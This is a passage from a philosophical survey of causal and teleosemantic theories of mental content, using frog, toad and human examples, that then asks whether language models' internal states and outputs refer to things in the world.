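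One of the patterns is present in every case, so the disjunction of all the patterns is too. Schulte therefore requires that the content be the most natural of the normal causes, meaning the least disjunctive. If several are equally natural, the content must be the nearest of them, which gives *red* and not *potassium-rich* in the insect example.

The toad is a less secure example than it looks. Toads respond to an object's real size when they hunt, but Ewert and colleagues reported that the activity of T5(2) cells in their paralysed toads depended on the size of the image. Paralysis may have disabled whatever toads use to judge distance, so these cells may well respond to real size in a toad that can move. In 1978, though, nobody had the measurements to explain how a toad's brain works out an object's size from the size of its image.

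Garson thinks Schulte has narrowed a good idea of Dretske's for no reason. Dretske argued that if a state has two triggers, such as a sight and a sound, it would be arbitrary to say the state is about either trigger rather than the thing that produces both. A constancy mechanism is only one way that many kinds of stimulation can lead to the same state. Schulte could reply that he wanted a theory of perception, not of every state that several senses can trigger, but Garson prefers the more general theory if both solve the problem equally well.

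Dretske had a different answer to the suggestion that the state is about the list of triggers. Suppose a kangaroo rat can recognise rattlesnakes by sight and by sound, and can learn to recognise them by smell. Any list of triggers will be out of date once the rat learns a new one, but the state has been about rattlesnakes all along. Garson calls Schulte's appeal to naturalness ad hoc and prefers Dretske's answer because it relies only on the fact that some animals can learn in this way.

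However, Garson describes the rat's mechanism as having the function of responding to whatever stimuli its learning recruits. This description still refers only to stimuli, and it stays accurate as the rat learns to respond to new ones. To rule it out, Dretske needs to say that the rat's learning recruits those stimuli *because* they go with snakes. That seems true, but it returns us to the question of what explains the animal's success, and a snake, a predator and a thing that bites all explain it. Schulte (2022), in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, replied that Garson's criticisms fail, and also criticized the Dretskean alternative.

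### What stays constant in the light

Balthazar objects more directly to Schulte that something at the eye stays constant too. If a white surface sits next to a grey one that reflects half as much light, the white surface might send 6 units of light to the eye in bright light and the grey one 3. When the light fades to half its strength, they send 3 and 1.5. The white surface now sends less light, but it is still the brightest patch in view. A very simple visual system could achieve constancy by treating the brightest patch as white, and Balthazar says that many scientific models of colour constancy are more complicated versions of this idea.

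In both lights, then, the system's "white" state has two constant causes, a white surface and a patch of light brighter than its neighbours. Schulte's first condition doesn't determine which of them the state represents. The difference matters when the lighting is uneven. Suppose the white surface is in shadow and sends only 3 units, while the grey one is in strong light and sends 4.5. The system now treats the grey surface as white. This is an illusion if the state represents the surface, but if it represents the brightest patch of light, the system has made no mistake, just as Ada makes no mistake about the fox if D means *dog-or-fox*.

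Schulte could answer that whiteness is more natural than being the brightest patch in view, because being the brightest is a relation between several things. Balthazar replies that relations such as distance and causation can be perfectly natural. He adds that an object's colour also depends on relations. An object absorbs light of a certain energy because that energy matches the gap between two energy levels of its electrons, and the light it doesn't absorb gives it its colour.

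The general point is probably more important than the chemistry. A constancy mechanism can only work on the signals it receives. If it produces the same state in ten different situations, the signals in those situations must have something in common, if only that the mechanism treats them alike. Constancy can make this common feature very complicated but can't remove it, so Schulte's solution depends on the claim that natural causes are better candidates for content than complicated ones. Lewis made a similar claim to rule out bizarre interpretations. The claim doesn't presuppose content, but it needs its own defence, and it may not rule out Balthazar's brightest patch, which isn't very complicated.

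Balthazar also points out that an ability to compensate for changes does not help rule out the retinal pattern if the animal's ancestors never used that ability. Suppose toads had evolved where worms always appeared at the same distance and in the same light. The same retinal pattern would have been present at every successful catch, even if toads *could* have coped with other distances. On a selected-effects theory, only what actually happened matters, so the retinal pattern would qualify as a normal cause along with the worm. Schulte might accept this odd result, since real toads presumably hunted in more varied conditions.

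### Living with indeterminate content

Daniel Dennett thought we should stop looking for a single answer about the frog. He imagined a zoo without flies, where keepers launch food pellets past the frogs. The frogs do well, and after some generations none of them has ever seen a fly. It seems reasonable to say that their eyes now detect pellets, but nothing inside a frog had to change for this to become true, and it didn't become true on any particular day. Dennett concluded that there are no facts about what the frog's state means beyond the facts about what it does for the frog, and these don't always give a single answer.

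In a 1998 paper, David Papineau also accepted that the contents of simple animals' states may be indeterminate. On his later account, a representation draws a line between the possibilities that would make it true and those that wouldn't. If the content of the frog's state is indeterminate, part of that line would be blurred. When a fly buzzes past and the frog snaps, its state is true on every proposed content. When a stray electrical discharge makes the frog snap at nothing, its state is false on every one. When a pellet goes past, its state is true on some proposed contents and false on others, and there would be no fact about whether the frog was wrong.

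This still allows the frog to make some mistakes, but not the one philosophers have argued about most. One reason to insist on a definite answer is that content is supposed to explain behaviour. Neander argued that the science of vision needs her answer, because physiologists explain how toads recognise prey by finding out how cells combine information about an object's size, shape and direction of movement. Saying only that the state means *food* doesn't explain how the toad recognises its prey.

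That is a good reason for the explanation to mention shape and movement, but it can mention them as causes without saying that the toad is *right* about the cardboard. A biologist who wants to know why toads turn towards such things will mention food. As with the kimu and the red flag, the two accounts predict the same behaviour and disagree only about whether it is a mistake. Whether it is a mistake doesn't seem to affect what the toad does next, unless the toad learns from the experience.

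Frances Egan would let scientists' purposes determine what the toad's state represents, as she would for mental content in general. A causal theorist who accepts indeterminacy can instead say that several contents fit the toad's history and that no scientist's interests can make one of them correct.

In *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, Mann and Pain (2021) defend functional theories on related grounds. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin had objected that these theories account only for a poorer kind of relation between minds and the world. A richer kind would distinguish between two ways of thinking about the same thing, so that a creature could represent something as a fly without representing it as food. Mann and Pain argue that functional theories don't have to account for such distinctions. If they are right, the frog is not a counterexample, but we still need to explain how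 people come to think in ways that do make these distinctions.

### From frogs to people

Ada's thoughts can't be as indeterminate as the frog's. Artiga and Sebastián consider the suggestion that predators represent only things that *look* like bees. They answer that people, at least, can think about bees themselves, since otherwise nobody could understand the discussion. Likewise, we can argue about whether the frog represents flies, food or small dark moving things only because we can think about each of them separately.

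This also makes people better test cases than frogs. We know before we have any theory that Ada's D means *dog* and not *dog-or-fox*, so we have reason to doubt a theory that implies otherwise. We don't know in advance what the frog's state means, so when a theory implies that the frog is thinking about food, we can check that only against our feeling that it sounds right, and other people's feelings differ.

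A theorist who tolerates indeterminacy in frogs still has to explain why there is so much less of it in people. Papineau explains the difference by saying that people have beliefs and desires that work together. The frog's state leads more or less directly to a snap, whereas Ada's thought leads to different actions depending on what she wants. If she wants to return a lost dog to its owner, a fox that looks like a dog won't satisfy that desire. But this helps only if her desire is already definitely about dogs, and Papineau's account of desire has trouble explaining how it could be.

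The many uses of D help with this, because few contents fit them all. A frog uses its state for one thing, and *fly*, *food* and *small dark moving thing* all fit that use in an ordinary pond. Ada can also discover her mistake when the fox walks under the street lamp. A frog might do something similar if it learned to leave pellets alone, and the content of its state would then be a little more definite. The difference between frogs and people would be one of degree, which would help explain why we find it easier to say what a dog or a monkey is thinking than what a frog is thinking.

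Dennett held that human thoughts also get their meaning from what they do, and that when this doesn't settle what a thought is about, nothing else does. This makes little difference to the choice between *dog* and *dog-or-fox*, which Ada's behaviour does settle. It matters more for undetached dog parts, since whatever she does to a dog she also does to its parts. She can count, though, and she will say that there is one dog in the garden although it has many parts. Quine's answer was that we could reinterpret her words for counting as well. But then we have to reinterpret much of what she thinks about number and sameness to keep *undetached dog part* as the content of D, whereas we can change the frog's content from *fly* to *food* without reinterpreting anything else about the frog.

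## Which causes count for language models and other artificial systems

A language model is a computer program that estimates which words are likely to follow a given stretch of text. A model trained only on text often produces the word "cat" without ever having had direct contact with a cat, whereas a frog that snaps at a pellet has usually encountered real flies. Philosophers disagree about whether the model's internal states or sentences are about anything outside the text, and several have used causal theories of content to approach the question.

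Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, trace the question to Stevan Harnad, who in 1990 imagined trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry leads only to other entries, never to the things the words refer to. Harnad was thinking of programs that manipulate symbols. Language models calculate with vectors, which are lists of numbers, but it is no clearer how a list of numbers could be about cats than how a symbol could.

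### From the cat to the model

Suppose a cat lies down on a mat. The causal chain from the cat to the inside of a language model goes roughly like this:

1. Someone sees the cat and comes to believe that it is on the mat.
2. She writes "the cat sat on the mat" on a website.
3. A company collects her sentence, along with a vast amount of other text, to train a model.
4. Software splits the text into words or parts of words and assigns each one a vector. (Engineers call these pieces "tokens", but they are not tokens of a representation in the sense used so far.)
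5. The training program hides the next word, and the model calculates a probability for every word that might come next. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to make the right word more probable.
6. After a great many adjustments, some internal state becomes active when a user types "cat". Call this state V.

Schüle explains in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2024) that a word's vector also depends on the surrounding words, so "play" gets one vector in "the children play" and another in "theatrical play". V may therefore respond to "cat" in a sentence about pets but not in one about jazz musicians.

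The disjunction problem arises because V has many causes. It might activate on "kitten", on the French word "chat", or on a description of a small animal that purrs. Some writers of the training text had mistaken a fox for a cat, and novelists had often seen no animal at all. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply Fodor's problem directly to machine learning. They point out that a model's internal state may correlate with distant objects, nearer causes, background conditions and errors, and that we can't tell from the correlations which of these is the content.

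The distality problem arises because the light, the writer's eyes, her belief, her sentence and the stored text all lie between the cat and V in the causal chain. The coextension problem arises because every cat that anyone wrote about had undetached parts, which were present whenever the cat was.

The distality problem is especially acute for a model that learns only from text. Dogs helped to shape Ada's D and also trigger it, whereas cats helped to shape V but only text triggers it. Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, adds that words often occur without the things they refer to, because people write about what is absent, past, future or imaginary. A doggish pattern on Ada's retina is good evidence of a dog, but the word "cat" on a screen is poor evidence that a cat is nearby. So if we choose among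 V's causes by how closely V correlates with each, we will choose the word, because V correlates with it much more closely than with the animal.

Someone who thinks that V means *cat* could borrow Dretske's answer about the kangaroo rat, whose state is about rattlesnakes because several different signs of them trigger it. By the same reasoning, if "kitten" and the French "chat" also trigger V, V isn't about any single word. But the rat's learning groups the sight and sound of rattlesnakes because both go with snakes, while the training program groups "cat" and "kitten" because they occur in similar sentences. The words occur in similar sentences because people use them for the same kind of animal, but the program responds only to the sentences.

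### Borrowing reference from speakers

Perhaps the word "cat" in a model's output refers to cats because people already use it that way. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, illustrate the idea with Luke, who first hears of the mathematician Peano when he reads that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. In fact, Gödel proved it. When Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he says something false about Peano, although he has never met Peano and couldn't tell him from Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in sand, they would say nothing about anyone. Luke's word refers to Peano because Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

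Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's lack of experience doesn't prevent it from referring to things. Whether it can refer depends on whether it belongs to a community of speakers in the relevant sense. They don't claim to have shown that it does, but they think the usual reasons for denying it are weak. They also imagine Izzy, who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through a text screen. They expect most people would accept that Izzy can refer to Peano.

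On this account, the word's history connects it to cats, so a weak correlation between the word and the animal doesn't matter. But that history includes people who intended to talk about cats. We can take their intentions for granted when explaining how a model *borrows* reference, but not when explaining how anything comes to have content. The account also concerns words in the output, so it doesn't explain what V represents.

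*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that a word's history is not enough for someone to refer to something with it. Saul Kripke, who did much to establish the historical view of names, held that someone who picks up a name must also intend to refer to the same thing as the people she learned it from. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that some such intention may be necessary, provided it can be as undemanding as a small child's. They leave open whether a model can have one.

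If the intention is necessary, something inside the model must have content before its words can refer, and we have to explain where that content comes from. Otherwise, we need another way to tell which systems borrow reference. A photocopy of Luke's message refers to Peano only because Luke's message does. But a model produces sentences nobody has written before, so we can't simply trace each one to an author.

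Borrowed reference may also be indeterminate. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model might belong to many communities at once. For example, "robin" refers to different birds in Britain and America, and a model trained on text from both countries has a history that leads to both birds. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that human speakers have the same problem on a smaller scale.

### Functions from training

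Coelho Mollo and Millière consider the model's internal states as well as its words. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) summarises the later version of their theory as two conditions. An internal state must stand in the right causal and informational relations to the world, though these needn't involve direct contact. A history of selection must also have given the state the function of carrying that information.

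They argue that a long chain through other people can satisfy the first condition. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can think about it because others have told us of it. They consider a language model one more link in such a chain of testimony.

The second condition is harder to meet, because whether a next-word prediction is correct depends only on the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore appeal to a later stage of training called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank several outputs for the same prompt according to norms such as truthfulness. A second network learns to predict their rankings, and its scores guide further changes to the model's weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the model acquires the function of producing true statements. If it then produces "Cats lay eggs", it has failed at a task in which success depends on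 facts about cats and not just on text.

People who rank a language model's outputs during training can reward only what they believe to be true, so they rank a false but convincing answer above a true one that looks wrong. By the test that Neander used for toads, the training therefore favours convincing answers rather than true ones. A defender could look further along the causal chain, as Millikan does when she appeals to the toad's meal, and reply that companies reward convincing answers because these are usually true and users want true answers. But this reply relies on the purposes of companies and users, and those purposes already have the kind of content that the theory is meant to explain.

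Fodor raised the same objection to the teacher in Dretske's theory. The objection is less damaging here, because Coelho Mollo and Millière want to explain how a model's states get content, and can take the content of human thoughts for granted. They say a state can depend on people for how it got its content without needing anyone's interpretation to have content. That seems right, since Ada's thoughts about uranium also depend on other people. But it means their theory can't explain the content of all thoughts unless another theory explains the content of human thoughts.

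Even if the whole model has the function of producing truths about cats, V might also contribute by tracking the word "cat". Schüle doubts that feedback of this kind significantly changes a model's internal representations, since earlier models without it had similar abilities. A theorist of function could reply that a state may gain a new function without changing internally, as when Dennett's frogs began to live on pellets. But V's new function would then have to come from how later training used V, and the fact that training rewarded true sentences doesn't show that it used V to track cats rather than the word.

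Adding cameras wouldn't automatically help. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a model trained on recordings of everything that millions of people have ever sensed and done. It would predict the next few seconds of a recording, just as a language model predicts the next word, and its contact with the world would be no more direct than a language model's. They hold that typical models trained to match images with captions also lack the right functions, though some text-only models may have them.

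They suggest more tentatively that some functions arise without human feedback. A model trained only on the moves of a board game might predict them by keeping track of the board, and so acquire the function of predicting legal moves. A prompt that sets a task with examples might also give the model a function, but only while it is responding to that prompt.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that the question is how representations connect with things in the world, rather than with other representations, but argues that they haven't answered it. In a post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that since 2023 models have become more multimodal and are more often part of systems that use tools. Such systems may get feedback from the world without a person judging it. For example, if a model writes a program and it crashes,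 the attempt has failed whether or not anyone believes the program is faulty.

### Matching the structure of the world

Shea holds that relations among a rat's brain cells can represent distances partly because those relations match the distances. Iwan Williams asks whether a language model's internal states could represent the world in a similar way. Abdou and colleagues (2021), for example, found that words for similar colours produced similar activity in several early models.

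Williams agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that a match between a model's internal states and the world isn't enough for those states to represent the world, because almost any structure matches some other structure. Williams requires the model to exploit the match, which means that the relations among its internal states must affect later processing, and how well those relations match the world must help explain the model's success.

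Williams cites Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) as some evidence for the first requirement. They identified a vector that changed a model's output from "Poland" to "Warsaw", and added it while the model was processing other countries. This often changed "China" to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu", or raised the rank of the correct capital, though in 37 per cent of cases it had no effect. At least in those models, then, some relations between vectors affected the output.

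The second requirement again raises the question of whether an internal state represents cats or the word "cat". The ways people use colour words match the relations among colours, so a model whose internal states match one will also roughly match the other. To separate the two, Williams uses cases where text and world differ. People may mention Australia more often with Sydney than with its capital, Canberra, and Nigeria more often with Lagos than with its capital, Abuja. Williams proposes altering a model's internal states to match more closely either the real capitals or the patterns in the text, then seeing which change improves the model's performance more.

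But we first have to decide what counts as good performance. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it. "Warsaw" would then be a false answer but still the most probable next word. Williams decides this by looking at which outcomes the training reinforced. Training on text prediction reinforces probable words, while human feedback can reinforce true answers. This avoids consulting the designers' intentions directly, but the same people rank the outputs, so we still have to ask whether they reward truth or only what they believe.

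Williams proposes this test but doesn't carry it out. The nearest experiment Williams describes is by Chen and colleagues (2023), who shifted a model's internal states away from those matching a city's real location. The model then did much worse at naming the city's country. But they didn't run the same test on the rival match, between internal states and patterns in the text. They also scored answers by whether they were true, although the models had learned only to predict text. Later models may behave differently, but an experiment on them would still need both comparisons.

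A test result in favour of the real capitals would be good evidence that the model represents more than text, but it would not rule out every rival. Whatever matches the real capitals also matches those listed in a reliable atlas. Similarly, a structure that matches the relations among cats will match those among undetached cat parts equally well.

### Denying that the outputs mean anything

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) imagined a highly intelligent octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded islanders. It studies the patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and answers one of them in place of the other. It has never seen a coconut and can't connect the signal for "coconut" with one. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn what the words mean. They also predicted that the octopus would fail if an islander asked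 how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière pointed out in 2023 that language models often gave plausible answers to such questions. This counts against the prediction, but it doesn't show that the models' answers were about coconuts.

On this view, a model's sentences, like "%", have only the meaning that readers give them. The view openly assigns all the content to people, so it doesn't assume content without saying so. If V represents nothing, there is also no need to choose among its causes. But someone can deny that the *outputs* mean anything and still accept that V has content. A rat's brain can represent a place even though the rat doesn't intend to refer to it. If referring requires an intention and representing doesn't, a model might represent cats, or at least words, even though its sentences refer to nothing.

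### What researchers can find inside a model

Language models are much easier to experiment on than toads. Researchers with access to a model can record all of its internal activity, change one state, and run the same sentence again. This work, called interpretability research, can show in detail what makes V active and what V does.

In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state to represent something. The state must carry information about that thing, and the system must be able to use the information. Using it must enable behaviour that concerns the thing and stays reliable when circumstances change a little. The state must also play a causal role in that behaviour. To test whether a model can use the information, Yetman suggests altering the state and checking whether the behaviour changes in a way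 that fits its supposed content. V would pass this test for the label "cat" if turning it up made the model write about purring and turning it down removed the cats from a story, whereas a state that merely correlates with cats might fail.

The experimenter has to propose a label before running this test, much as Mace and Roskies said neuroscientists do. This isn't circular, because a wrong label can fail the test. Several labels may pass, though, since changes to V that fit *cat* will usually also fit *the word "cat" and related words*. Yetman deliberately leaves open whether models represent the world or only text.

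Labels can also change as researchers try more inputs. Suppose V is active on fifty sentences about pet cats and on none about dogs, so a researcher labels it "cat". She then finds that sentences about lions activate it and changes the label to "member of the cat family". Next, she finds that V is active on a sentence that mentions a litter tray but no animal. She could widen the label again, or she could keep it and say that litter trays make the model "think" of cats, as the question about Fido makes Ada think of dogs. The recordings don't show which description is right.

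Huh and colleagues (2024) compared models trained on text with models trained on images. They found that the larger the models were, the more closely they matched in which pairs of inputs they treated as similar, and suggested that the models were converging on the structure of a single reality. Landau and Keren object that such a match can't establish what any particular state represents. They also report that Gröger and colleagues (2026) proved that larger models provide more opportunities for accidental correlations. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many of the apparent matches disappeared, although some local matches remained.

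Even if researchers had ruled out every accidental correlation, and knew every input that could activate V and everything V could affect, they would still have to decide which causes to leave out of the label. They can switch V on directly, as an electrode could switch on Ada's D, but nobody would label V "cat or researcher's intervention". A complete map would include the intervention among the causes without giving a reason to exclude it from the label. It would also trace V's causes back only as far as the text, so it would leave out the cats and the people who wrote about them. Adding their history would give us more candidates, and we would still need a rule for choosing among them. Egan would choose according to the researcher's purposes. Someone repairing the software that splits up text might say that V represents a word, while someone checking the model's answers about pets might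 say that it represents cats.

### Wu's presupposition argument

In the preprint *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) argues that five leading approaches, including teleosemantics and Fodor's view that we think in an inner language, can't explain how a system comes to have representations. Wu considers language models the first systems to perform well on cognitive tasks without clearly having acquired representations.

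Wu is asking about states that stand for something, that later processes use in ways sensitive to what they stand for, and that can be wrong by the system's own standards. This is a demanding sort of representation, and a vector that merely summarises patterns in text doesn't qualify. Wu claims that each of the leading theories starts from a system already organised to use such states.

Wu accepts that natural selection doesn't presuppose representation, but thinks teleosemantics runs into trouble with the systems that use a state after something else has produced it. Selection can give the state a function only if the state already guides behaviour in the right way, and Wu takes this to mean that the system already uses the state *as* a representation.

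But the rabbit's neurons can make it freeze before they represent anything. We can describe without mentioning content how this helped rabbits survive. On a teleosemantic theory, the neurons come to represent predators because of that history. The theory needs something that responds to the neurons, but the response doesn't have to be sensitive to content from the start.

Wu could reply that a rabbit's freezing isn't wrong by the rabbit's own standards, so teleosemantics explains something simpler than the representations Wu has in mind. That may be true, but it would show that the theory is incomplete, not that it is circular. Wu also distinguishes how representation begins from what fixes a state's content, so even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that a restriction on the causes of V has to presuppose what V means.
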